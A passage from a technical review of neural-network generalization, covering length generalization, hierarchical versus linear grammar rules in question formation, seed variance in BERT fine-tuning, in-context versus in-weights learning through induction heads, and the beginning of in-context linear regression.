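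Changing a task's format gives stronger evidence because the underlying function stays the same. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions and had the network write down the running parity, which makes a short program possible. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every run was perfect on 50-bit strings. In the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they added written steps that require a longer program, and accuracy on longer inputs fell.

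Diversity in the training data also mattered. Networks trained to count sequences of a single length did not generalize to other lengths at all. Networks trained on addition written from the most significant digit failed on long chains of carries until training included chains of many different lengths. This fits the idea that narrow training data allow networks to learn a shorter but wrong program, although the team didn't identify which wrong programs the networks had learned.

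The conjecture is hard to test strictly because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program that fits a training set, so a task may count as hard only because researchers haven't found a short program for it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether tasks with short programs are easy to learn, arguing that a large, randomly initialised transformer would tend to mix many computations. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds loops to RASP-L, which allows programs for parity, addition and copying. It reports that transformers that reuse their layers do better on longer inputs.

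Failure on longer inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned a different rule. Hahn and Rofin point out that because sensitive rules are fragile, a network could come very close to the right solution for parity and still fail on long inputs.

Abbe and colleagues examined the learned rule more directly, using strings of fixed length and limiting how many bits could be −1 in training. For three-bit parity with at most one −1, the rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits every training input, but it gives −3 instead of +1 when two bits are −1. In a 15-bit version, they measured the coefficients an MLP had learned. As they lowered the limit on −1s, the full parity term shrank and the lower-degree terms grew.

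### From the conjecture to theorems

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. From the transformers that can read up to n symbols and fit the target on all inputs up to length n/2, the learner selects one with a nearly minimal complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and attention heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention that depends on position. For large enough n, the selected transformer is correct up to length n if a single idealised transformer, with limited use of positions, can compute the target at every length. C-RASP, a language of counting programs, helps to establish which tasks meet this condition. In experiments, the theory correctly predicted successes and failures of ordinary transformers on a range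 of tasks.

The theorem doesn't say how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds on that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a learner that always picks the least complex C-RASP program that fits the training data. For one class of programs whose parameters have precision at most T, seeing every string up to a length on the order of T² is enough to identify the right program. For a richer class with up to K heads, the sufficient length is T raised to a power that grows with K.

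Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, found that increasing the length of training examples can be exponentially more efficient than increasing their number. But theorems of this kind often leave out the training process. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) omits it deliberately because gradient-based training is so hard to analyse, so it remains open whether gradient descent would learn the same rule as the idealised learner.

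## Grammar: word order against sentence structure

The grammar experiments leave out a type of sentence, as the Boolean experiments left rows out of a table. English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. If a statement has two auxiliaries, the linear rule moves the first one, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. Identifying that auxiliary depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses. The two rules agree on many sentences.

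| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The cat does chase the dogs that don't bark. | Does the cat chase the dogs that don't bark? | Does the cat chase the dogs that don't bark? |
| The cat that doesn't sleep does purr. | Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr? | Does the cat that doesn't sleep purr? |

In the second statement, a relative clause ("that doesn't sleep") separates the subject from the main verb, so the first auxiliary is the wrong one to move. Researchers train networks on questions of the first kind only, then test them on the second. During training, the networks also copy statements of both kinds unchanged, so they have seen statements of the second kind but not the matching questions. The usual score counts only the first word of the question. The hierarchical rule scores 100%, the linear rule 0%, and a random choice among "do", "does", "don't" and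 "doesn't" 25%.

The test comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias towards it. Researchers can check whether this bias is necessary by training networks that don't have it built in.

### The first tests, on recurrent networks

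*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 for each combination of six designs and two small artificial versions of English. Only the GRU (a gated network similar to an LSTM) with attention strongly favoured the main auxiliary. All six designs chose it more often when auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which gives a further clue to sentence structure. Random initialisation also mattered, since most LSTMs with attention scored low but one was almost perfect.

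The first-word score overstates how well these networks form questions. In the best design, only 3% of the full outputs both put the main auxiliary at the front and removed it from its old place. In 24%, the network put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "Does the cat that sleep does purr?" Children learning English make other mistakes with these questions, but this one never appeared in an earlier study of children.

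*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) added a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present. In "The cat by the dogs slept", the verb becomes "sleeps" if it agrees with its subject and "sleep" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Every ordinary recurrent design made the verb agree with the nearest noun, with median scores of 4% or less. This included the designs that had tended to follow the hierarchical rule for questions, so that tendency was not a general bias towards sentence structure.

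Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM came from the range of their internal values. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count word positions. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's values, its median score on questions rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

Only networks that processed each sentence along its correct syntax tree generalised by the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. The same design scored 5% and 7% when given the wrong trees. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the architecture.

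### Longer training or a different objective

Transformers at first seemed to support that conclusion. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that they strongly preferred the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, reversed the result by training for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on the withheld sentences kept rising long after accuracy on familiar sentence types had levelled off, and reached about 80% on average, where earlier studies had reported less than 20%. Murty and colleagues called this structural grokking. Both rules give correct answers on new sentences of the familiar types, so testing on those sentences can't detect the change, as it can in ordinary grokking.

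The outcome depended on depth. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths from 2 to 10 layers. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Weight norm grew with the number of layers, so it didn't identify the best depth. A better indicator was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the network's own. But the best-fitting trees were close to correct syntax even in networks that failed the test, so roughly correct trees were not enough for a network to pass.

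Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too soon. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pointed to another difference, the training objective. The earlier studies had trained networks only to produce the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word, including those of the original statement.

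Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling did well on all of them. Models trained with it averaged about 75% on English questions over five seeds. Transformers trained with the older objective still did badly on questions after 300,000 steps, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation. A GRU also switched to the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model. But language modelling isn't always necessary, since three of five 12-layer transformers generalised perfectly when they were set up like language models but trained to predict only the output.

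The team also looked for the two rules by switching off attention heads. At step 15,000, one network chose the right auxiliary in 30% of the withheld sentences. A hierarchical subset of its heads scored 100% on them and a linear subset scored 0%, while still handling the familiar sentences. The linear subset became detectable at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, and both lasted to the end of training. The team searched using examples of the behaviour they were looking for, which might have created the subsets, but they found neither in untrained networks. They also found no linear subset after adding 10,000 training examples that contradicted the linear rule. So a network can start following a new rule while keeping the circuit for the old one.

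### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when the network has to model whole sentences, because a grammar built from phrases can then be the simpler description of the data. They tested the idea with Bayesian reasoning, in which

log posterior = log likelihood + log prior, up to a constant.

The likelihood measures how well a grammar fits the data. The prior is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules; at the paper's main setting, each additional symbol at least halves it. The task was subject–verb agreement, and the data were sentence types such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The team compared four kinds of grammar:

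- a hierarchical grammar, in which verbs agree with their subjects
- a linear grammar, which builds sentences from left to right and makes verbs agree with the nearest noun
- a list of every sentence type in the data
- a one-state grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other

| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Fit | Posterior | 12 types: prior | Fit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
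| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

On the varied data, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one (by 23), but its prior is worse by 252. The linear grammar needs 63 rules and the hierarchical one needs only 38, because a hierarchical grammar can define a phrase once and use it in several positions. When the data has only 12 sentence types, there is little to reuse, and the one-state grammar has the highest posterior.

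Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from the 120 types produced the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. Those trained on as many sentences from the 12 types were right about half the time, favouring neither rule. The account therefore predicts that varied data, with phrases that recur in different positions, will favour the hierarchical rule. It uses the same trade-off between fit and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues apply to in-context learning.

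Two datasets are weak evidence for a general criterion, and the smaller one fits it less well than it seems to. If we compare only the two agreement rules, the hierarchical grammar also scores better on the 12 types, by 17, yet the networks had no preference. The prediction is correct only because the comparison includes the one-state grammar, and the experiment doesn't show that the networks had learned anything like it. However, the ranking on each dataset stayed the same when the team varied the prior.

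The account also covers only agreement, since turning statements into questions would require a more complicated kind of grammar. It doesn't explain why very deep networks fail or why the hierarchical rule is learned late. Since it predicts only one outcome per dataset, it also can't explain why runs on the same data end differently.

### Which sentences decide the rule

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) looks for the answer to the last two questions in the training data. It keeps the ambiguous questions, changes only the statements in the copying task, and trains models from 50 random seeds on each version. In a centre-embedded statement, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr". In a right-branching statement, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The cat does chase the dogs that don't bark".

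Every network answered the familiar questions perfectly. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule for questions. Without any centre-embedded statements, no network learned that rule across 50 seeds. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a network needs to predict the next word. In right-branching sentences, each verb comes soon after its subject, so nearby words are enough. Centre embedding puts clauses of varying length between the subject and its verb, which makes tracking the sentence structure more efficient than relying on nearby words.

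Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Making 1% of the copied statements right-branching noticeably reduced hierarchical generalisation. With 99% right-branching statements, the networks reliably learned the linear rule. Without the remaining 1%, which were centre-embedded, accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing. Even to learn the linear rule, the networks seem to need a few examples of the sentence type on which the test depends.

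Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the withheld questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes between consecutive measurements. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% scores 0.6, and a steady run scores 0. Steady runs ended at almost exactly 0% or 100% whatever the mixture, and with some mixtures, steady runs on identical data ended at opposite extremes. Unsteady runs kept swinging between the rules, even though their training loss and their accuracy on familiar sentences were stable.

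The number of distinct sentence structures mattered separately from their type. With fewer than five structures among centre-embedded statements, networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had seen and guessed on the rest. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Diversity had the same effect in data that favoured the linear rule, so it makes a network more likely to learn a general rule, and the type of sentence determines which rule it learns.

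On this view, structural grokking happens because parts of the data favour different rules. When nearly all the data favour one rule, the network learns it without a long delay. This may be compatible with the grammar posterior, since a left-to-right grammar should describe centre-embedded sentences least compactly. Qin and colleagues could have tested this directly by computing posteriors for their mixtures, but they didn't.

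### Equal test scores, different generalisation

These experiments used small networks and artificial sentences, but runs with different random seeds can also generalize differently on ordinary text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 identical copies of BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each one further on the MNLI dataset. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

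They then used a diagnostic set, HANS, to detect networks that classify a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing on HANS gives 50% accuracy.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new examples of the training kind | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
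| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, subject followed by a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

These differences were almost invisible on the ordinary test, where two runs agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. All 100 networks got nearly all of the passive sentences wrong, so results didn't vary by seed on every type of sentence.

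The steady runs on question formation divided into perfect and failing groups, but the BERT networks did not, so most of them probably use some mixture of word overlap and syntax. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss surface has many minima that are equally easy to reach. Later evidence fits this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the networks that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

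Variation between seeds can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), whose tasks include question formation, argues that when runs cluster around success and failure, a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a sudden jump in ability.

### Language models trained on ordinary text

Larger models trained on natural text learn much of English syntax, but their training data aren't ambiguous in the controlled way these tests require. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, and tested them on question formation and three other constructions. About 0.22% of the training sentences directly distinguished between the two question rules. The neural models scored above chance with as little as 10 million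 words but improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew. Adding biases inspired by human cognition improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help on these constructions.

There are signs of late generalisation in this setting too. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compares test sentences whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text with sentences whose key phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, models generalised to the second group only after a delay. This resembles ordinary grokking more than a switch from the linear to the hierarchical rule, because the study compares seen and unseen phrases.

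*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on 18 small grammars. Half of the grammars had rules based on sentence structure, and half had rules based on word position, such as "insert a word at position 4". The paper argues that the models process the two kinds with separate mechanisms. This resembles the two sets of attention heads that Ahuja and colleagues found, but here each grammar was a separate task, so the mechanisms weren't alternative ways to fit the same data.

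Larger models may also vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions became similar early in training, then moved apart, and later slowly converged again only in larger models. But models can make similar predictions on ordinary text while following different rules, as the BERT runs showed.

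The closest recent equivalent of the original test is *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), which trained small transformers first on one language, with or without sentences that reveal the hierarchical agreement rule, and then on English text with such sentences removed. On a synthetic English test where guessing gives 50%, the revealing sentences raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5% when the first language was German, and from 51.2% to 51.8% when it was Japanese. Even when the first language was English, accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%. That gain depended on shared vocabulary, since the transfer failed when the same English words had different token numbers in the two stages. The networks' knowledge of hierarchy was apparently tied to particular words, which may be why Qin and colleagues saw such strong transfer from copying to questions, two tasks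 with the same small vocabulary.

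## Classifying images from examples or from memory

A transformer can label a picture by recalling the label from training, which is in-weights learning (IWL), or by finding a similar picture earlier in the same input and copying that picture's label, which is in-context learning (ICL). Training often moves from ICL, the more general procedure, towards IWL, which relies on stored answers. This is the opposite of the direction in grokking.

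In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues designed a task that either strategy can solve. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label. The network receives eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then has to predict the label of a ninth drawing, the query. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight drawings belong to the query's class, so the network can copy their label. Three more belong to another class, so picking the most common label doesn't work. Labels never change during training, so the network can also memorise them.

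After training, two kinds of test sequence show which strategy the network uses. In the ICL test, the drawings come from two unfamiliar classes, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so memory doesn't help and guessing is right half the time. In the IWL test, no drawing in the context belongs to the query's class, so the context has no correct label to copy, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 times.

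### How an induction head copies a label

The copying circuit is usually an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) in two different layers. Suppose the context has a drawing of the letter ka labelled 17 and a drawing of beta labelled 42, and the query is a new drawing of ka. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the process into four steps:

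1. In the first layer, each label attends to the position just before it, so 17 attends to the first drawing of ka.
2. The head copies the content of that drawing into a separate part of the label's residual stream. The position of 17 now also holds the information that a ka came before it.
3. In the second layer, the query compares its own content with these copies and attends to the label whose copy matches.
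4. The second head copies 17 to the query's position, and the network outputs it.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer isn't enough because the label and the query initially share no information. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the first layer as chunking each drawing and its label into a single token, and the second as matching and copying. The circuit doesn't depend on having seen the character before, so it also works on new characters.

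### Which data favour copying

Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers and varied one property of the data at a time. A higher proportion of bursty sequences led to more ICL and less IWL. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 12,800, by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. ICL emerged only when the data had both properties. Each class appears less often when there are more classes, but that doesn't fully explain the effect. A network trained on 1,600 classes memorised them more slowly than one trained on fewer, even for the same number of exposures to each class.

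Variation within a class also favoured ICL, which surprised the team. Such variation makes both strategies harder, but it hinders memorising more. Giving each class several possible labels, with only one in use in any sequence, had a similar effect.

In these experiments every class was equally common, and networks that were better at one ability were worse at the other. Word frequencies in natural text are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r^α. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes supply about 29% of the drawings, while the 10,000th supplies about one in 100,000. Networks trained on such data memorised the ten most common classes but never the rare ones, and they still used the context to classify unfamiliar classes. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and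 colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned ICL in any setting the team tried.

Reddy reproduced the main effects using random vectors instead of drawings and a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. The network may learn to memorise classes and to copy from the context independently, at different speeds, until together the two strategies have removed the loss. More classes and more variation slow memorising, while more examples in the context speed up copying. With α = 1, the network quickly memorises the common classes, but the rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to form. After that, little error remains to drive further memorising.

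The induction head appears suddenly. Reddy studied this by adding training sequences with new classes, which the network can solve only by copying a label from the context. Accuracy on these sequences first rose slowly from about 3% to 12.5%, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. Then it jumped to nearly 100%, just as the first head began attending to the previous token and the second to the correct label.

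To test whether the slow phase prepared the jump, Reddy built a three-parameter model of the induction head and removed the parameter that lets the query favour labels over other tokens. The jump still happened. Reddy explains the jump by arguing that copying depends on nested steps, which training learns one after another, and that this nesting creates cliffs in the loss surface.

### Which circuit is ready first

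In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) put the idea of different speeds into equations. Each of their tokens holds an item and its label, so one attention layer is enough for copying. A context has N = 100 items from a fixed collection of K, each labelled +1 or −1. Networks memorised the labels when K was well below about 10,000 and copied them when K was well above it.

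It would be natural to think that the larger collections exceed the network's memory. However, the MLP had enough capacity for every size tested, up to 50,000 items. Nguyen and Reddy instead treat the output as the sum of two independent scores, one from the MLP's memory and one from attention. The attention score depends on two strengths: β, for matching the query to the right item, and w, for copying its label. Early in training,

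dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c/N) · w · e^β.

Here c is the average probability that the memory still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends only on the memory. As the network memorises, c falls, and both strengths grow more slowly. In this kinetic competition, the two circuits don't interfere with each other's weights, but if the network finishes memorising first, no errors are left to drive copying, so copying never develops.

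The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N · e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. In separate experiments on MLPs alone, the time needed to memorise K items grew as K^0.7. Setting these times equal gives the threshold:

K* ∝ (N · e^(−β₀))^(1/0.7)

The threshold should therefore grow as N^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply it by about 2.7. The measured exponent in trained transformers was 1.41. This strongly supports the account for this small network, because the 0.7 came from experiments without attention.

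Since the threshold depends exponentially on β₀, random initialisation matters most when K is near it. In about 250 runs with K near the threshold, some learned to copy fairly early and nearly all the others never did. Random labels also help the model learn to copy, because the correct label is slightly more likely to be in the majority, which pushes w in the right direction. When every context contained exactly 50 items of each label, many more runs failed to learn ICL.

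### Copying that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps and found that ICL appeared and then gradually disappeared while the training loss kept falling, a pattern called transience. All their training sequences were bursty, so copying a label from the context would have solved every one. More classes slowed the disappearance and a moderately skewed distribution (α = 1) delayed it, but at α = 2 ICL never emerged.

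A penalty on squared weights stopped the fading for as long as the team trained, although it left little or no IWL, and too strong a penalty brought the fading back. The team concluded that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorising. If so, the efficiency account of grokking would predict that weight decay favours copying, as observed, but it doesn't explain why memorising replaces copying without weight decay. The team suggested that a stored answer eventually reaches a lower loss because attention always gives some weight to the wrong positions and so can never match perfectly.

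Nguyen and Reddy propose another explanation, that the penalty itself causes the fading. After the network has come to rely on copying, it continues to memorise very slowly. As memorising removes the last errors, the penalty shrinks w to zero. But this can't explain the original finding, because the 2023 networks lost ICL with no penalty, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's networks lost it only when they regularised attention more heavily than the MLP.

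### A hybrid of memory and context

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyze part by part, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. The data had 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each. Each sequence had two labelled drawings followed by a query drawing, and one of the labelled drawings came from the query's class.

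The team used four tests. Suppose that in training class A always has the label 24, B has 25 and C has 31, and that the query is a drawing of A:

| Test | Labelled drawings in the context | Answer from copying | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A is 0, B is 1 | 0 | not available |
| IWL | B is 25, C is 31 | not available | 24 |
| CIWL | B is 24, C is 31 | not available | 24, which is in the context |
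| Flip | A is 25, B is 24 | 25 | 24 |

On the flip test, the network mostly answered 25 early in training and 24 at the end. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both strategies, in changing proportions. By the end of training, it could recall the query's label only if that label was somewhere in the context. The team named this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network chose correctly between the two labels in the CIWL test 98.7% of the time at the end of training, but it got only 0.08% of the IWL test right even in a much longer run. Almost none of its late strategy was pure memory, although the 2023 paper had described the change as a shift from ICL to IWL.

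In both strategies, a second-layer head compares the query with the information at each label's position and copies the matching label. The strategies differ only in the first layer. During ICL, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it, as in any induction head. Later, they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that each label's position then holds a typical representation of the class, learned in training, but they couldn't verify this directly.

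They tested the division of labour by swapping weights between different points in the same training run. When they replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point and kept training the second, the balance between the strategies stopped changing.

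### Why the rivals help each other

Sharing a layer may explain why ICL appears at all when training ends with a different strategy. The team trained a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that only copying worked, and the network got stuck for a long time. Copying had been easier to learn when another solution also worked. A network given the second layer from the end of an ordinary run learned to copy quickly.

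That ordinary run had gone through a copying phase, which might have shaped its second layer. So the team trained another network on sequences that only CIWL can solve, and took its second layer at different points. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still made copying learnable, but earlier and later ones did not. A network that had fully learned CIWL before moving to ordinary sequences never developed ICL. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

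They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Blocking attention to the previous token prevented ICL but hardly affected CIWL, so ICL isn't a necessary step towards CIWL. The team then switched off the three first-layer heads that had carried the copying circuit and trained again from the same initial weights. ICL still emerged, though slightly later, which showed that the circuit wasn't already present at the start by luck.

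A toy model puts the account into one formula. Four vectors stand for parts of the circuits, with stars marking their target values:

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the next. The vector a is the first-layer part of ICL, d is the first-layer part of CIWL, and both strategies need b and c. The last term penalises having a and d together. Because d has 160 components and the others have 20, d takes longer to learn. In simulations, a grew first, then shrank to zero as d grew. It shrank because μ was positive, so ICL could never bring the loss quite to zero. With μ = 0, a remained and d disappeared.

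Under the model, ICL should persist if it fits the data as well as CIWL does. ICL has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL matches it with a label that never varies. The team removed this disadvantage by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query, and ICL persisted. Variation within classes therefore helps ICL emerge when it occurs across the training set, but eventually works against ICL when it makes the query differ from the drawing in the context.

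With the same change, ICL also showed no sign of declining in 12-layer transformers with MLP blocks. This result is less conclusive because ICL fades so slowly in these larger networks that it had not disappeared without the change either. In some two-layer networks with MLP blocks, ICL faded and then returned, so a network may still switch strategies after it appears to have settled on one.

### Rare tokens and the four directions

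*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) derives the competition from the weights of an attention-only transformer. In the paper's simplest task, the input is a list of token pairs and the network must complete the last pair. Each common token usually has the same partner, which the network can memorise. Rare tokens never occur in two different sequences, so the network can only copy their partners from the input.

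Musat and colleagues prove that a low-dimensional set of weight settings is invariant, meaning that if training starts inside the set, gradient descent never leaves it. For a network of two layers with one head each, the set has 28 dimensions. The proof uses the gradient averaged over all possible data and holds fixed the matrices that determine what each head copies. They have only experimental evidence that training moves towards the set from an ordinary starting point.

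Learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. Three of them form an induction head and the fourth is memory:

- α makes the first layer attend to the previous token.
- β makes the second layer match the current token with what the first layer stored.
- γ makes the output read the token that the second layer retrieved.
- δ makes the output give the current token's usual partner directly.

When the team confined training to these four directions, it proceeded much as it had in the full network.

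Memory developed first in this task, and it weakened the gradient that builds the induction head. If f is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner, a second theorem gives the remaining fraction of that gradient as

f + (1 − f)v,

for a large vocabulary and a fully developed memory. With 10% rare tokens and v = 5%, the fraction is 0.145, so the induction head receives about a seventh of the gradient it would otherwise get. With 50% rare tokens it receives just over half. This is the same mechanism as in Nguyen and Reddy's equations, since copying learns only from the errors that memory leaves. A third theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times in a very long context, the gradient for copying is about b times as large.

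The order here differs from that in the experiment with drawings, where ICL came first and memory slowly replaced it. Here memory requires only one direction, while the 2025 network had to store 12,800 classes of varied drawings. So neither strategy is generally faster to learn.

### Several induction heads in one network

In a model with three layers of one head each, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and all three versions solve the task. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which version formed. The boundaries separating the version that uses layers 2 and 3 from the other two were very sharp, so a tiny change in the starting weights could change which version formed. The boundary between the two versions that use layer 1 was not sharp.

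A circuit's own starting strength does not reliably predict the winner here, whereas in modular addition the frequencies that started strongest usually survived. To win, the version in layers 1 and 2 needed a large starting weight in its own circuit and another in the rival circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the second weight strengthens that rival, which then suppresses the version in layers 1 and 3. Their training curves from 12 seeds seem to support this, but predicting the winner would require knowing how all three circuits interact.

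### Keeping both abilities

Training on data that require both strategies is a direct way to obtain both. Reddy's network learned both when some sequences had new classes and others had no example of the query's class. A Zipf distribution over classes also works, at least for the common ones. Without such data, the 2023 team knew of no effective method except stopping training at the right time.

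Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, changed the architecture instead. They attribute the conflict to the transformer encoding the context and the query in the same space. In their design, CoQE, one encoder processes each image separately. A transformer then uses the labelled examples to produce a vector for each class among them, which temporarily replaces the stored vector for that class. The score for a class is the dot product of its vector with the query's.

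CoQE reached 91% on the ICL test and 89% on the IWL test, but only with random noise added to the scores during training. Without noise, IWL rose to almost 100% and ICL fell to 55%, close to guessing, so separate encoding alone did not produce both abilities. Two earlier remedies, the penalty on squared weights and a method that makes the network temporarily forget stored associations, did worse than an ordinary transformer in the same comparison. Chen and colleagues also replaced the images with token embeddings from three Llama language models. With these inputs, ordinary transformers stayed at chance on the ICL test, while CoQE scored between 65% and 80% and lost less than three percentage points on the IWL test.

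## In-context regression: retrieving known tasks or solving new ones

A transformer that labels drawings can rely on stored labels or on the examples in its input. The same two strategies are possible when a transformer predicts numbers. In linear regression both have exact formulas, so researchers can measure how close a network is to each one throughout training. They have also tried to calculate when it will switch from one to the other.

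Each task is a weight vector w. The network receives pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and

y = w · x + noise,

and has to predict y for the last x. Before training, the researchers draw D weight vectors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Each training sequence uses one of these vectors with new inputs and new noise, so the tasks repeat but the sequences don't. D is the task diversity.

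### Two ways to estimate a slope

The memorising predictor stores the D weight vectors and averages them. In the average, the vector wᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples in the context and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which stores no tasks and estimates

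ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y is the vector of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for new tasks from the same Gaussian.

With one-dimensional inputs, a task is the slope of a line. Suppose the training slopes are 2 and −1, σ² is 0.25, and the context has two examples, at x = 1 and x = 2, whose noise happens to be zero.

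| True slope | Example outputs | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (in training) | 2 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1 (new) | 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.95 |

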